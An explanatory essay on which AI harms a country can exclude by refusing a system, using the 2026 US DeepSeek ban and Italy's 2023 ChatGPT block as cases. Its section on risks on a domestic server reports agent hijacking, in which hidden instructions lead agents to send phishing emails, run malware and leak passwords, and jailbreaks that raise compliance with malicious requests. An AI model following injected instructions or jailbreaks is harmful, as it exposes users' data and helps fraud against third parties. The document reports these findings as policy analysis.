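# Which AI harms a country can opt out of and which it cannot

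## What it means for a country to opt out of a harm

A country opts out of a harm from artificial intelligence (AI) when it avoids that harm by refusing to admit, buy or use a system, without needing anyone else to act. Refusal works well against some harms but does not stop others, because people abroad cause them, trade brings them in, or they spread everywhere once they occur. A government therefore has to know which kind of harm it faces before it chooses between a domestic law, a condition on imports and a treaty to protect its residents.

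Belgium's federal government was able to opt out of one AI harm on its own. On 11 September 2025, its minister for government modernisation banned the AI system of the Chinese company DeepSeek from all federal government services. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records the ban as preventive. Government services had listed their AI tools in June, and the minister's circular cited the risk of sending data to DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the US Department of Homeland Security gave American civilian agencies a similar order in 2026, which did not cover private computers. An official file reaches a chatbot only if someone types or uploads it, so an office that stops using the chatbot stops new files from leaving that way. It needs no help from China, DeepSeek or any other government to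 do this.

A hospital can be attacked from abroad with an AI model that its own country has banned. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them. The company counted at least 17 potential victims in a single month, including health-care organisations and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). Refusing to buy Claude would not have protected any of these victims, and a government that had banned it at home would still have had no power over a criminal working in another country. Such attacks can also disrupt patients' care. After a cybersecurity incident in October 2026, which may or may not have involved AI, the University of New Mexico Health System sent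 ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, as SecurityWeek reported in *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

An excludable harm is one that a country can keep from its residents by its own action, whatever other countries do. Spillover is the part of a harm that reaches a country from AI that people build or use outside it. Most harms are excludable in part. A faked video of a politician may be made at home or abroad, and a domestic ban covers only the video made at home. A hospital can get some protection from cyberattacks by keeping backups and repairing its software. Such defences count as the country's own action and make the harm partly excludable, but they are not a way of opting out, because they don't involve refusing anything.

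### Public goods and the area a rule should cover

The vocabulary comes from the economics of public goods. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, separated ordinary goods from goods that everyone can consume at once. If a town has X loaves of bread, the amounts that its residents eat add up to X. If it has X units of clean air, each resident breathes the whole of X. Economists also ask whether a supplier can keep people out, and the two properties together give four kinds of good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, illustrate them with international examples:

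| | One user leaves less for others | One user leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier can keep others out | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| Supplier cannot keep others out | Common good: ocean fish | Public good: a stable climate |

A harm is excludable if the people it would affect can keep it away, whereas a good is excludable if its supplier can keep people from enjoying it. Customs officers can turn back a dangerous toy, for example, but not smoke from a factory across the border.

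Where exclusion fails, countries share the benefits of protection but pay for it separately. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups supply too little of such things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 4 to each of five countries. The measure is worth 20 to the group, but a country that acts alone pays 10 to receive 4. Each country does better to free-ride, or wait for another to pay. If one of the five stood to gain 12, it would pay for the measure by itself, and Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply AI safety in this way for their own reasons. They add that powers acting separately may provoke one another into racing, which would undo some of the gain.

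How much one careful country achieves depends on how its efforts combine with those of other countries. Sometimes the total effort matters, as it did when countries phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer. Sometimes a single success serves everyone. For example, a mathematical method for verifying that an AI system behaves as specified would need to be invented only once. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, and Blomquist and colleagues compare unsafe AI development to a disease that arises in one place and crosses borders. If three imaginary countries have safety scores of 9, 9 and 2, their total is 20 and their best score is 9, but in a weakest-link problem all three are only as safe as the country that scored 2. The two careful countries would gain nothing by going from 9 to 10 and would do better to spend the money on helping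 the third.

Olson (1969) asked in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* which level of government should do what, and his answer became a standard rule in the study of federal states. As Feld states it in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the people who benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it should be the same group. A town can look after its own street lamps, but a river that runs through three provinces needs an authority covering all three. By the same reasoning, a rule on AI should cover the same area as the problem it addresses. When people in one country harm people in another, the victims' government has the motive to act but does not govern the territory where the harm originates.

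### Five routes by which a harm arrives

AI harms reach a country's residents by five routes, and a single system can send harm along several of them.

| Route | Illustration | What refusing the system at home does |
|---|---|---|
| Use at home | A clerk gives confidential files to a chatbot | Prevents the harm as far as it prevents the use |
| Acts from outside | A foreign gang uses AI to break into a hospital | Almost nothing |
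| The making of the system abroad | A foreign firm trains a model on residents' photographs without asking | Comes too late for the photographs, though it costs the firm some sales |
| Markets | A foreign client replaces a call centre with software | Nothing for the lost contract |
| Events that spread everywhere | Someone releases an engineered virus | Nothing, unless the release would have happened at home |

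When a harm comes from AI use within a country, the country can address the cause by refusing that use. But an AI system operated abroad can cause harm there without entering the country. Only its output has to enter, as an email, a telephone call or malicious code, and these travel over networks that the country wants to keep open for other reasons.

Most governments have little direct power over how AI systems are made, because so few countries make them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 64.5% of the "notable" AI models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. The research organisation Epoch counts a model as notable if, for instance, it set a new record on a test, drew more than a million monthly users or cost over $1 million to train. For nearly every other country, decisions about what goes into a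 leading model therefore fall under another country's law.

"Harm" may be the wrong word for market harms. When a worker loses a job because a foreign client has bought software, the loss is real, but the client saves money and its customers may get a cheaper service. Economists therefore usually treat such a loss differently from pollution, where the damage may not be matched by anyone else's gain. The loss still matters to the worker's country, especially if the savings stay abroad, but it is a weaker reason than pollution for asking other countries to stop what they are doing.

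Countries are least able to opt out of harms that spread everywhere. Even if a country bans every AI model, its people could still catch a virus that someone elsewhere designed with one. This is an example of the weakest-link problem, in which every country's safety depends on the country with the weakest safeguards.

### Three questions and a worked example

Three questions show how far a country can opt out of a given harm:

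1. Does the harm need someone to use the system inside the border?
2. Can the state stop that use?
3. What does stopping it cost?

Whether a country can opt out of a harm is usually a matter of degree. If a state blocks a website, residents may still reach it through a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. They may also run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use on their own computer. Use that continues despite a ban is called leakage. Unlike spillover, leakage comes from the country's own residents, who are at least within the jurisdiction of its police and courts.

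Suppose an AI system does 100 units of harm a year to the people of a country, and 80 of these depend on use inside the country. The government bans the system and stops 70% of that use. If harm falls in proportion to use, the ban removes 56 units (100 × 0.8 × 0.7). Of the 44 that remain, 24 come from domestic use that continues despite the ban (leakage) and 20 don't depend on domestic use (spillover). Stricter policing that stopped 90% of domestic use would remove 72 units, but no amount of domestic policing would reduce the spillover. If only 10 of the 100 units had depended on domestic use, even a perfect ban would have left 90.

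The ban is worthwhile only if the 56 units of harm it prevents exceed the benefits lost plus the cost of enforcement. Suppose that home use was worth 60 units a year to the users. Stopping 70% of it removes 42 units of benefit, leaving the country 14 units ahead before the cost of enforcement. A ban that some people evade can still be worth having, because evasion reduces the harm prevented and the benefits lost in the same proportion. The case for a ban is weaker if the people who evade it are the ones who do the most harm with the system, because stopping 70% of the use then stops much less than 70% of the harm.

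Abstention, the choice not to use AI or a given system, may also increase the harm that comes from outside the country. Suppose the country's hospitals had used the banned system to find flaws in their own software. Without it, attacks from abroad do 30 units of harm a year instead of 20. The ban now reduces total harm by 46 units. After subtracting the 42 units of lost benefit, its net gain falls from 14 units to 4, which modest enforcement costs would cancel.

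Real harms have no common unit, so nobody can add a leaked medical file to a lost job without first deciding how bad each one is. The people who lose by a ban are also often not the people it protects. Officials can still use the arithmetic to find where they disagree. For example, two officials who disagree about a ban may agree on how harmful the system is and differ only on how many people would evade the block.

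The same questions apply to one person. Suppose the 100 units are now the harm to a single resident, with 30 from her own use of the system, 50 from use by others in the country and 20 from abroad. She can remove the 30 by not using the system, though this may hurt her at work if her employer expects her to use it. Her abstaining does not stop a clinic from uploading her records, a bank from using software to judge her loan application or a classmate from faking a picture of her. A government could prevent at least some of those 50 units, so a country may be able to exclude a harm that its residents cannot exclude individually. The case for a ban is strongest where people in the country harm one another. It is weaker where a harm falls only on a user who understands it, because she can protect herself by abstaining, without taking the system away from neighbours who want it.

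### National rules, trade measures and agreements

Governments can respond in three ways. National rules bind people and organisations inside the country. The narrowest is a procurement rule, such as Belgium's, which governs what public bodies may buy or run but does not restrict private users. An access ban goes further and keeps a system from users in general by blocking its site, removing its app or forbidding its sale. For online AI, it has the same effect as an import ban.

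Trade measures are conditions or bans on imports or exports. A government may use one to keep a product out, or to change how foreigners make the product by admitting only goods that meet a standard. This second use can influence conduct abroad that no procurement rule affects, and its effect depends on how much foreign producers want access to the market. International agreements bind other governments directly, provided that those governments sign and comply.

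Blomquist and colleagues warn that effort is wasted on individual firms if a safety measure needs states to coordinate, and on negotiating a treaty if each organisation could carry out the measure alone.

The most direct attempt to sort the cases is *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which examines nine policy areas for four conditions that give states a reason to act together. The first is cross-border externalities, which are effects on people outside the country where the activity takes place and include the spillovers defined above. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to escape stricter rules. This could lead to a race to the bottom, with governments loosening their rules to keep or attract developers. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) identifies that danger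 in military AI, where a state with laxer rules might gain an edge. The third is uneven capacity, which means that some states cannot supervise AI even if they wish to. Part of the reason is physical. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) indicates that a state with large AI data centres on its territory has leverage over developers that other states lack. The fourth is interoperability, the ability of different countries' rules and technical standards to work together. Without it, markets fragment and a safety measure may stop working at the border.

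On these four counts Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international action in five areas:

- oversight of the companies that supply computing power
- content provenance, meaning records of where an image or text came from
- the testing of models
- the monitoring of incidents
- procedures for managing risk

International coordination has lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias reduction, according to work in which the think tank Centre for Future Generations took part. The Centre concludes that governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international coordination.

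The framework covers more than whether a country can opt out of a harm, and only cross-border externalities bear directly on that question. A country might be able to exclude a harm entirely and still want common standards, so that its companies don't have to build a separate product for every market. The framework also sorts policy areas, which are broader than individual harms. For example, an employer can stop a clerk from pasting files into a chatbot but not a foreign firm from collecting residents' photographs, and both fall under data privacy. A "lower or mixed" score for data privacy as a whole is therefore compatible with a strong case for international action on the photographs.

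Bengio and colleagues name the same four problems as reasons for international coordination, but they also list its drawbacks. It constrains national sovereignty and leaves less room for countries to try different rules and learn from the results. Negotiations can drag on among governments with different priorities and values. A country may also lose some freedom to fit its rules to its own culture, economy and institutions. These drawbacks matter most where national rules work, because there a government gives up an effective tool. A domestic ban offers little protection against an engineered virus or an attack from abroad, so in those cases a government gives up less by accepting shared rules, although it may still dislike the terms. Poorer countries have a particular reason to dislike them because, as Blomquist and colleagues observe, they may fear that safety requirements drawn up by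 the leading AI states will slow their own access to the technology.

International bodies have launched many AI initiatives but have so far gained little power. Using a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues count 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. Many of the best-known, such as the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, are recommendations that no court enforces, and there is no central institution.

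National rules can also contribute to international ones. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led first to safety reforms within the United States and later contributed to international standards, and Blomquist and colleagues find similar histories in aviation and food safety. They suggest that AI could follow the same path, with local problems leading to local rules and then to shared ones. These precedents suit harms that begin small and in one place, where a country can learn from an accident and pass the lessons on to its neighbours. They are less reassuring for an event that spreads everywhere the first time it happens, and the same researchers expect that adding safety measures to powerful systems will be far harder after release than before.

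## The United States bars DeepSeek from government systems

In the summer of 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The public learned of the order on 19 October, a day before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) dates the order's release to 24 July, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

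The order requires agencies to remove the DeepSeek chatbot and any "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that it also binds contractors and subcontractors. An agency that wants to keep a product must ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for an exception and show a compelling reason, such as damage to essential work. According to Bot Mutiny, agencies had 60 days to apply after the order was issued. If the count began on 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. In that case, a supplier that first heard of the ban in October was too late to ask its government customer to apply.

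Mullin acted under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. A council of officials reviews public and secret information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence services, and the supplier has few ways to challenge an exclusion.

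A government can adopt a procurement rule quickly because it acts as a customer and doesn't have to prove a crime. Such a rule also leaves officials a great deal of discretion, which they can use against domestic companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes how an appeals court read the same law broadly when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain.

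### The alleged harms and China's reply

Mullin's main concern was data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where, he wrote, the law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' infrastructure. Users give the company personal details when they open an account, and DeepSeek may also "digitally fingerprint" them, recognising them by the technical traits of their devices. Staff may also type sensitive material into the chat. Mullin warned that Chinese officials could combine this material with public information to learn about American citizens and government programmes. He added that the models might contain malware and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

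Most of these are claims about what could happen. Mullin's sources included DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional committee's report and a security company's analysis of the app. This evidence is a reasonable basis for choosing a supplier, but it would be a weak one for forbidding private citizens to use a product. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns also apply to American chatbots, which collect what people type. The difference is which government can compel the company to hand over that text.

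The day after the order became public, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security", according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused China substantive harm, the state-run Global Times reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026).

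Governments routinely refuse suppliers on security grounds, and trade agreements allow security exceptions, so the objection is weaker against a rule for government offices than it would be against a ban on private sales. It has some merit as a criticism of singling out DeepSeek. Mullin named no other Chinese developer, although American officials have also worried about Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. If the danger is that Chinese law applies to servers in China, the same danger exists with any company that keeps its servers there. An official who loses access to DeepSeek could switch to another Chinese chatbot unless the agency blocks that one too.

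DeepSeek's models remain widely available in the United States and mostly free. The order does not restrict personal use, as Udinmwen notes, so a Treasury employee barred from opening the app at work can still open it on her own phone, and nothing technical stops her from asking it about her work. Days before the order became public, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described this as the general American approach: procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors, but no blanket ban.

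### Earlier measures in 2025

Other governments had acted against DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after its R1 model made the company famous. Some restricted its use only among their own staff, while data-protection regulators tried to protect everyone.

| Place | Measure | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | On 30 January the data-protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | The company |
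| Taiwan | From 31 January the government barred DeepSeek from public bodies | Public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Australia | On 4 February the Home Affairs department ordered its removal from federal systems and devices | Federal bodies |
| Virginia | On 11 February the governor barred it from state devices and networks | State executive agencies |
| South Korea | Several ministries blocked it in February, and the privacy regulator had new downloads suspended from 15 February to 28 April | Ministry staff; the company |
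| Berlin | On 27 June the data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | The app stores, which had to decide whether to remove it |

The bans on government use resemble the American order but are mostly narrower, because they cover the app or service and not everything built with the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* records that Virginia's governor cited unencrypted data transmission and the model's failure to block harmful prompts. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state order that also barred anyone from using DeepSeek over state wireless networks, so it applied even to visitors' own phones while they were connected. At that time, each American federal agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek, and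 the Commerce Department was among those that did.

Restricting DeepSeek for the whole population was difficult because the company was abroad. It told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, first asked DeepSeek to comply with European data law or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and she could not compel it, so she reported the app to Apple and Google, which do business in Germany and are required by European law to examine reports of illegal content.

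South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to change its conduct. It found that the company had sent users' personal data abroad without their consent, and had sent the text of their prompts to a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Mullin's concern was that prompts reach companies in China and that Chinese officials read them. The finding confirms only the first part. DeepSeek revised its privacy terms, and the app returned to the stores in April. People who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension, so the measure did more to pressure the company than to block access.

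### How the route of use changes the data risk

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the same model can reach a government office in several ways, and they carry very different risks for data.

Suppose an official pastes a draft report on farm subsidies into DeepSeek's own app. The phone sends the text, along with account and device details, to DeepSeek's servers in China, which run the model and return a reply. A later ban cannot retrieve the draft, but an agency can prevent such transfers by removing the app and blocking the company's website on its network.

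Now suppose the agency downloads the weights and runs them on a server in Virginia. The official's draft goes only to that server. DeepSeek does not receive the text or the official's name, and it cannot tell that anyone used the model. The weights are numbers that other software multiplies and adds, so they cannot contact China by themselves. The server would work just as well without an internet connection.

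A local copy still carries security risks. Some file formats for weights can hide a harmful program, which is one way a model could "contain malware", and security staff can check for it before loading the file. The danger is greater if the agency connects the model to an agent, a program that can send emails or run commands based on the model's output. An agent can send data out regardless of who owns the server.

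A software company can also download the weights, train them further on its own examples (known as fine-tuning) and sell the result under its own brand. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a task, such as sorting benefit claims, but much of what the model learned before usually remains. The official's draft now goes to wherever the software company runs its product. If that is a data centre in Ohio, DeepSeek does not receive the draft, even if the agency does not know it is using a DeepSeek model. But an agency that does not know this loses the chance to check for the model's other faults.

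Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway pass each request to one of many models and hosts, which makes it harder to see where the request goes. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which reproduces a report it attributes to the BBC, warns that federal agencies could be using DeepSeek through gateways by accident. Whether data leaves the country then depends on which host the gateway picks. An agency can control this by limiting the gateway to approved hosts.

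A rule meant only to protect data could therefore forbid agencies to send official text to servers in China, whoever developed the model. It would cover the DeepSeek app and every other Chinese chatbot with servers there, but would still allow copies of the models on American machines. Mullin's order instead removes DeepSeek's models even from American machines and does not mention other Chinese companies. Removing the local copies makes sense only if the models themselves are dangerous.

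### Risks that remain on a domestic server

The US government has tested for such dangers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The center ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, so the results do not depend on data going to China.

One group of tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the material an agent is working on, such as an email it has been asked to sort. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instruction. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. This puts an agency's data at risk even when no Chinese server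 is involved, because the thief could be anyone who can email the agent.

The evaluators also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. When they used it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

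In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that 19% of the programs written by a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 had severe security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when its researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. They suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might have had side effects on unrelated work, but did not conclude that anyone had planned this. An agency that used the model to write software could install such flaws even if it sent no data abroad.

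These figures call for some caution. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI, and "12 times more likely" does not show how often the agents failed. All the tested models date from 2025, and DeepSeek released a new one in April 2026. A company that fine-tunes a model may remove some of its faults or add new ones. The results support a ban on one developer no more strongly than they support testing each product before an agency uses it.

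The faults also harm different people. Agent hijacking and insecure code harm the agency that uses the model, so the agency can avoid both by not using it. Compliance with malicious requests mainly harms other people, such as fraud victims. A fraudster can download the weights and run them at home regardless of what software the Treasury buys. A procurement rule can therefore do little to reduce the danger measured by the 94% figure, the most alarming in the evaluation.

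### Tracing DeepSeek inside other products

Agencies can find the DeepSeek app by searching their devices for its name. Finding every product "developed using" DeepSeek is much harder, partly because the phrase has no settled meaning. It might cover a product that sends requests to a DeepSeek model, or a program that contains no AI but whose author once asked DeepSeek for help with the code.

DeepSeek's own releases show how hard it is to define what the order covers. In January 2025 the company published versions of Llama, a model made by the American company Meta, that it had trained further on R1's answers, a process called distillation. These versions have Llama's architecture and most of its original training, but they also have reasoning habits learned from R1. They clearly fall under the order. It is less clear whether the order covers a model that an American company trained on a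 few thousand DeepSeek answers among millions of other examples, and an inspector could not easily detect that those answers had been used.

Contractors had faced a simpler version of this problem a year earlier. The first order under the 2018 law, issued in 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from work for the intelligence services. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that contractors may not supply an excluded company's products or use them in performing the contract, and must check a government website for new orders. The National Law Review advised contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they sold and used, but added that they could only guess what counted as prohibited "use". Acronis products are easier to trace because the company sells software under its own name, with invoices and licences, whereas a DeepSeek model can enter a product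 as a free download that leaves no invoice.

An agency can ask suppliers to declare which models they use. This is probably the most practical method, though it relies on the suppliers' honesty and on what their own suppliers have told them. If a supplier shares its model's weights, specialists can compare them with DeepSeek's, because fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly. If the agency can only send questions and read the answers, it has to look for telltale patterns in the text, which is much less reliable.

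In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a policy on AI in new contracts that agencies could use immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracts are the natural place to require such declarations because a supplier that makes a false one risks losing the business.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a Senate proposal that covers only the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. An agency could comply by removing one app and blocking one service. The proposal would not address hijacked agents or insecure code from a copy of the model on an American server, but it would cut off the main route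 by which data reaches China.

### Compliance and effects on private firms

There is no public count of the DeepSeek products agencies found and removed, or of the exceptions they received. Agencies that already blocked the app in 2025 may have had little left to remove. Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic until they had finished. Monitoring can reveal connections to DeepSeek's servers, but not a fine-tuned copy running in an American data centre.

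Private companies were turning to DeepSeek before the order became public. *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek ranked first on a spending tracker's list of "trending" suppliers in June 2026, as American firms looked for cheaper alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a list indicates growth rather than size, so DeepSeek's share of American business may still have been small. The tracker would also miss many firms that run the free weights on their own machines, since they pay DeepSeek nothing.

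The order may slow this growth even though it does not bind firms that sell nothing to the government. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect it to influence which models software companies and cloud providers choose. In a hypothetical case, a software company saves $200,000 a year by using DeepSeek, but a separate version for its government customers would cost $300,000 a year. It would do better to drop DeepSeek for all its customers. A company that saved $2 million a year would pay for the separate version.

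Chinese state media emphasise the cost to Americans. Li (2026) argues in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* that start-ups pay for Washington's restrictions. The experts in Zhang's article predict higher AI costs and less innovation, with little effect on the worldwide spread of Chinese models. Both outlets have an interest in that conclusion. Costs could plausibly rise for firms that give up a cheap model to keep a federal contract, but neither forecast measures the order's actual effects.

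### How much of the harm the order removes

The order probably removes most of the harm from civil servants sending official text to DeepSeek, because that harm depends on use inside government, agencies control their own devices and networks, and American companies sell capable substitutes. Some text will still leak through personal phones and careless use of gateways. The order is hardest to enforce against DeepSeek models hidden in other products, but these matter least for this harm, because a product that runs on an American server does not send its users' text to China.

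The order does much less for the privacy of Americans in general. The federal government has roughly two million civilian employees in a country of about 340 million, so even perfect compliance would change how less than 1% of the population works. Their files are more sensitive than most people's, which is a good reason to start with them. Everyone else can still give DeepSeek their medical questions or business plans, and can protect themselves only by avoiding the app or using a copy of the model run outside China.

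Extending the ban to private users would require an access ban, and open weights would limit what it could achieve. The US government could block DeepSeek's app and website, which would stop most of the flow of data to the company. But neither it, DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could recall the copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Fraudsters as well as honest users could keep using those copies. They matter little for privacy, since a copy on a person's own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek.

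## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT

OpenAI closed its chatbot ChatGPT to everyone in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023. The closure was sudden, applied to a whole population and had no counterpart in neighbouring countries. Economists have therefore used it as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that lets them compare similar people with and without a product. Their studies are among the few that measure what people lose by going without an AI system and how much they evade a block.

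On 30 March, Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A data breach reported ten days earlier had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. In its statement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the regulator objected that OpenAI gave people no information about its collection of their data and appeared to have no legal basis for using so much of it to train its models. It added that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI responded by shutting out Italian users itself, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records, so the Garante did not have to block the website.

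### What OpenAI changed to return

OpenAI offered to meet the regulator four days after the order. On 11 April the Garante set nine requirements, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and made the first seven a condition of lifting the block. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet them. It had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
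- show that notice to Italian users when they registered or returned
- let non-users object to the use of their data
- let anyone correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to such training if it relied on its own "legitimate interest" instead of their consent
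- ask users their age and turn away those who gave an age under 18

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI offered its new objection form to users throughout the European Union, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). People in other member states therefore gained a protection without losing access for a month. A child could get past the age check by typing a false age. The two remaining requirements, a publicity campaign and a plan for proper age verification, were due in May.

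### The effect on software developers

The most widely quoted estimate of the block's harm comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% for two working days. That figure covers only software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can download. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation normally published a release on 2.4% of days, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not change significantly, and the study found no effect on developers who listed no organisation.

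A larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that paper a year later. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared four working days before the block with the same four weekdays after it, using a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if activity rose by 1 point in Italy and by 3 points in the other countries, the method would attribute a fall of 2 points to the block. This is valid only if Italian activity would otherwise have changed as it did elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested this by repeating the analysis as if the block had happened a week earlier, and again as if it had happened in the week before Easter 2022, and found no similar effects.

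They found no significant change in overall output. Italians normally closed at least one "issue" (a recorded bug or task) on 1.4% of days, and the block reduced this by about 0.45 percentage points. Less experienced developers, defined as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became slightly more productive. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the code they proposed. The increase in accepted code remained clear after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes, but the evidence for the other changes weakened.

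ChatGPT's mistakes may explain why beginners did better without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and beginners are less likely to notice such errors. They also consider a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT was a distraction.

The study cannot show how much harm a long block would do. It covers four days of work on public projects, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. Its results are averages over all developers, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Suppose that losing the chatbot cut a user's output by 10%, that half of developers used it and that 40% of those users evaded the block. Average output would then fall by only 3%, which a study could easily miss. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian block, also notes that researchers who count evaders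 as people without access will underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT.

### How many people evaded the block

Italians started looking for ways around the block at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for virtual private networks (VPNs) without the block. Searches exceeded that estimate by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of about 21 points over the week. These points are on a 0-to-100 index of relative search interest, which does not measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

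The economists also counted users of Tor, free software that hides where a connection comes from. The number using its ordinary entry points barely changed, but the number using "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9% over the week.

Neither figure measures the share of ChatGPT users who evaded the block. Some people may have searched for a VPN without installing one, and those who already had one didn't need to search. Interest in VPNs faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this as a sign that people had found a way around the block, although some may have given up.

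Evidence from financial analysts suggests that many professionals stopped using the chatbot. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so news about a company would affect both groups. Judging by signs of AI-generated text in their work, the Italian analysts used AI less than the foreign ones during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts. This detection method is imperfect, but widespread evasion of the block would have left little difference in AI use between the groups.

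Employers' rules may help explain why analysts complied with the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so a bank employee might lose access at the office and regain it at home. If so, the block did the most harm at workplaces that follow the rules. People who evaded it got the least privacy protection, because a VPN hides a user's location but still sends the conversation to OpenAI.

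### The effect on share prices

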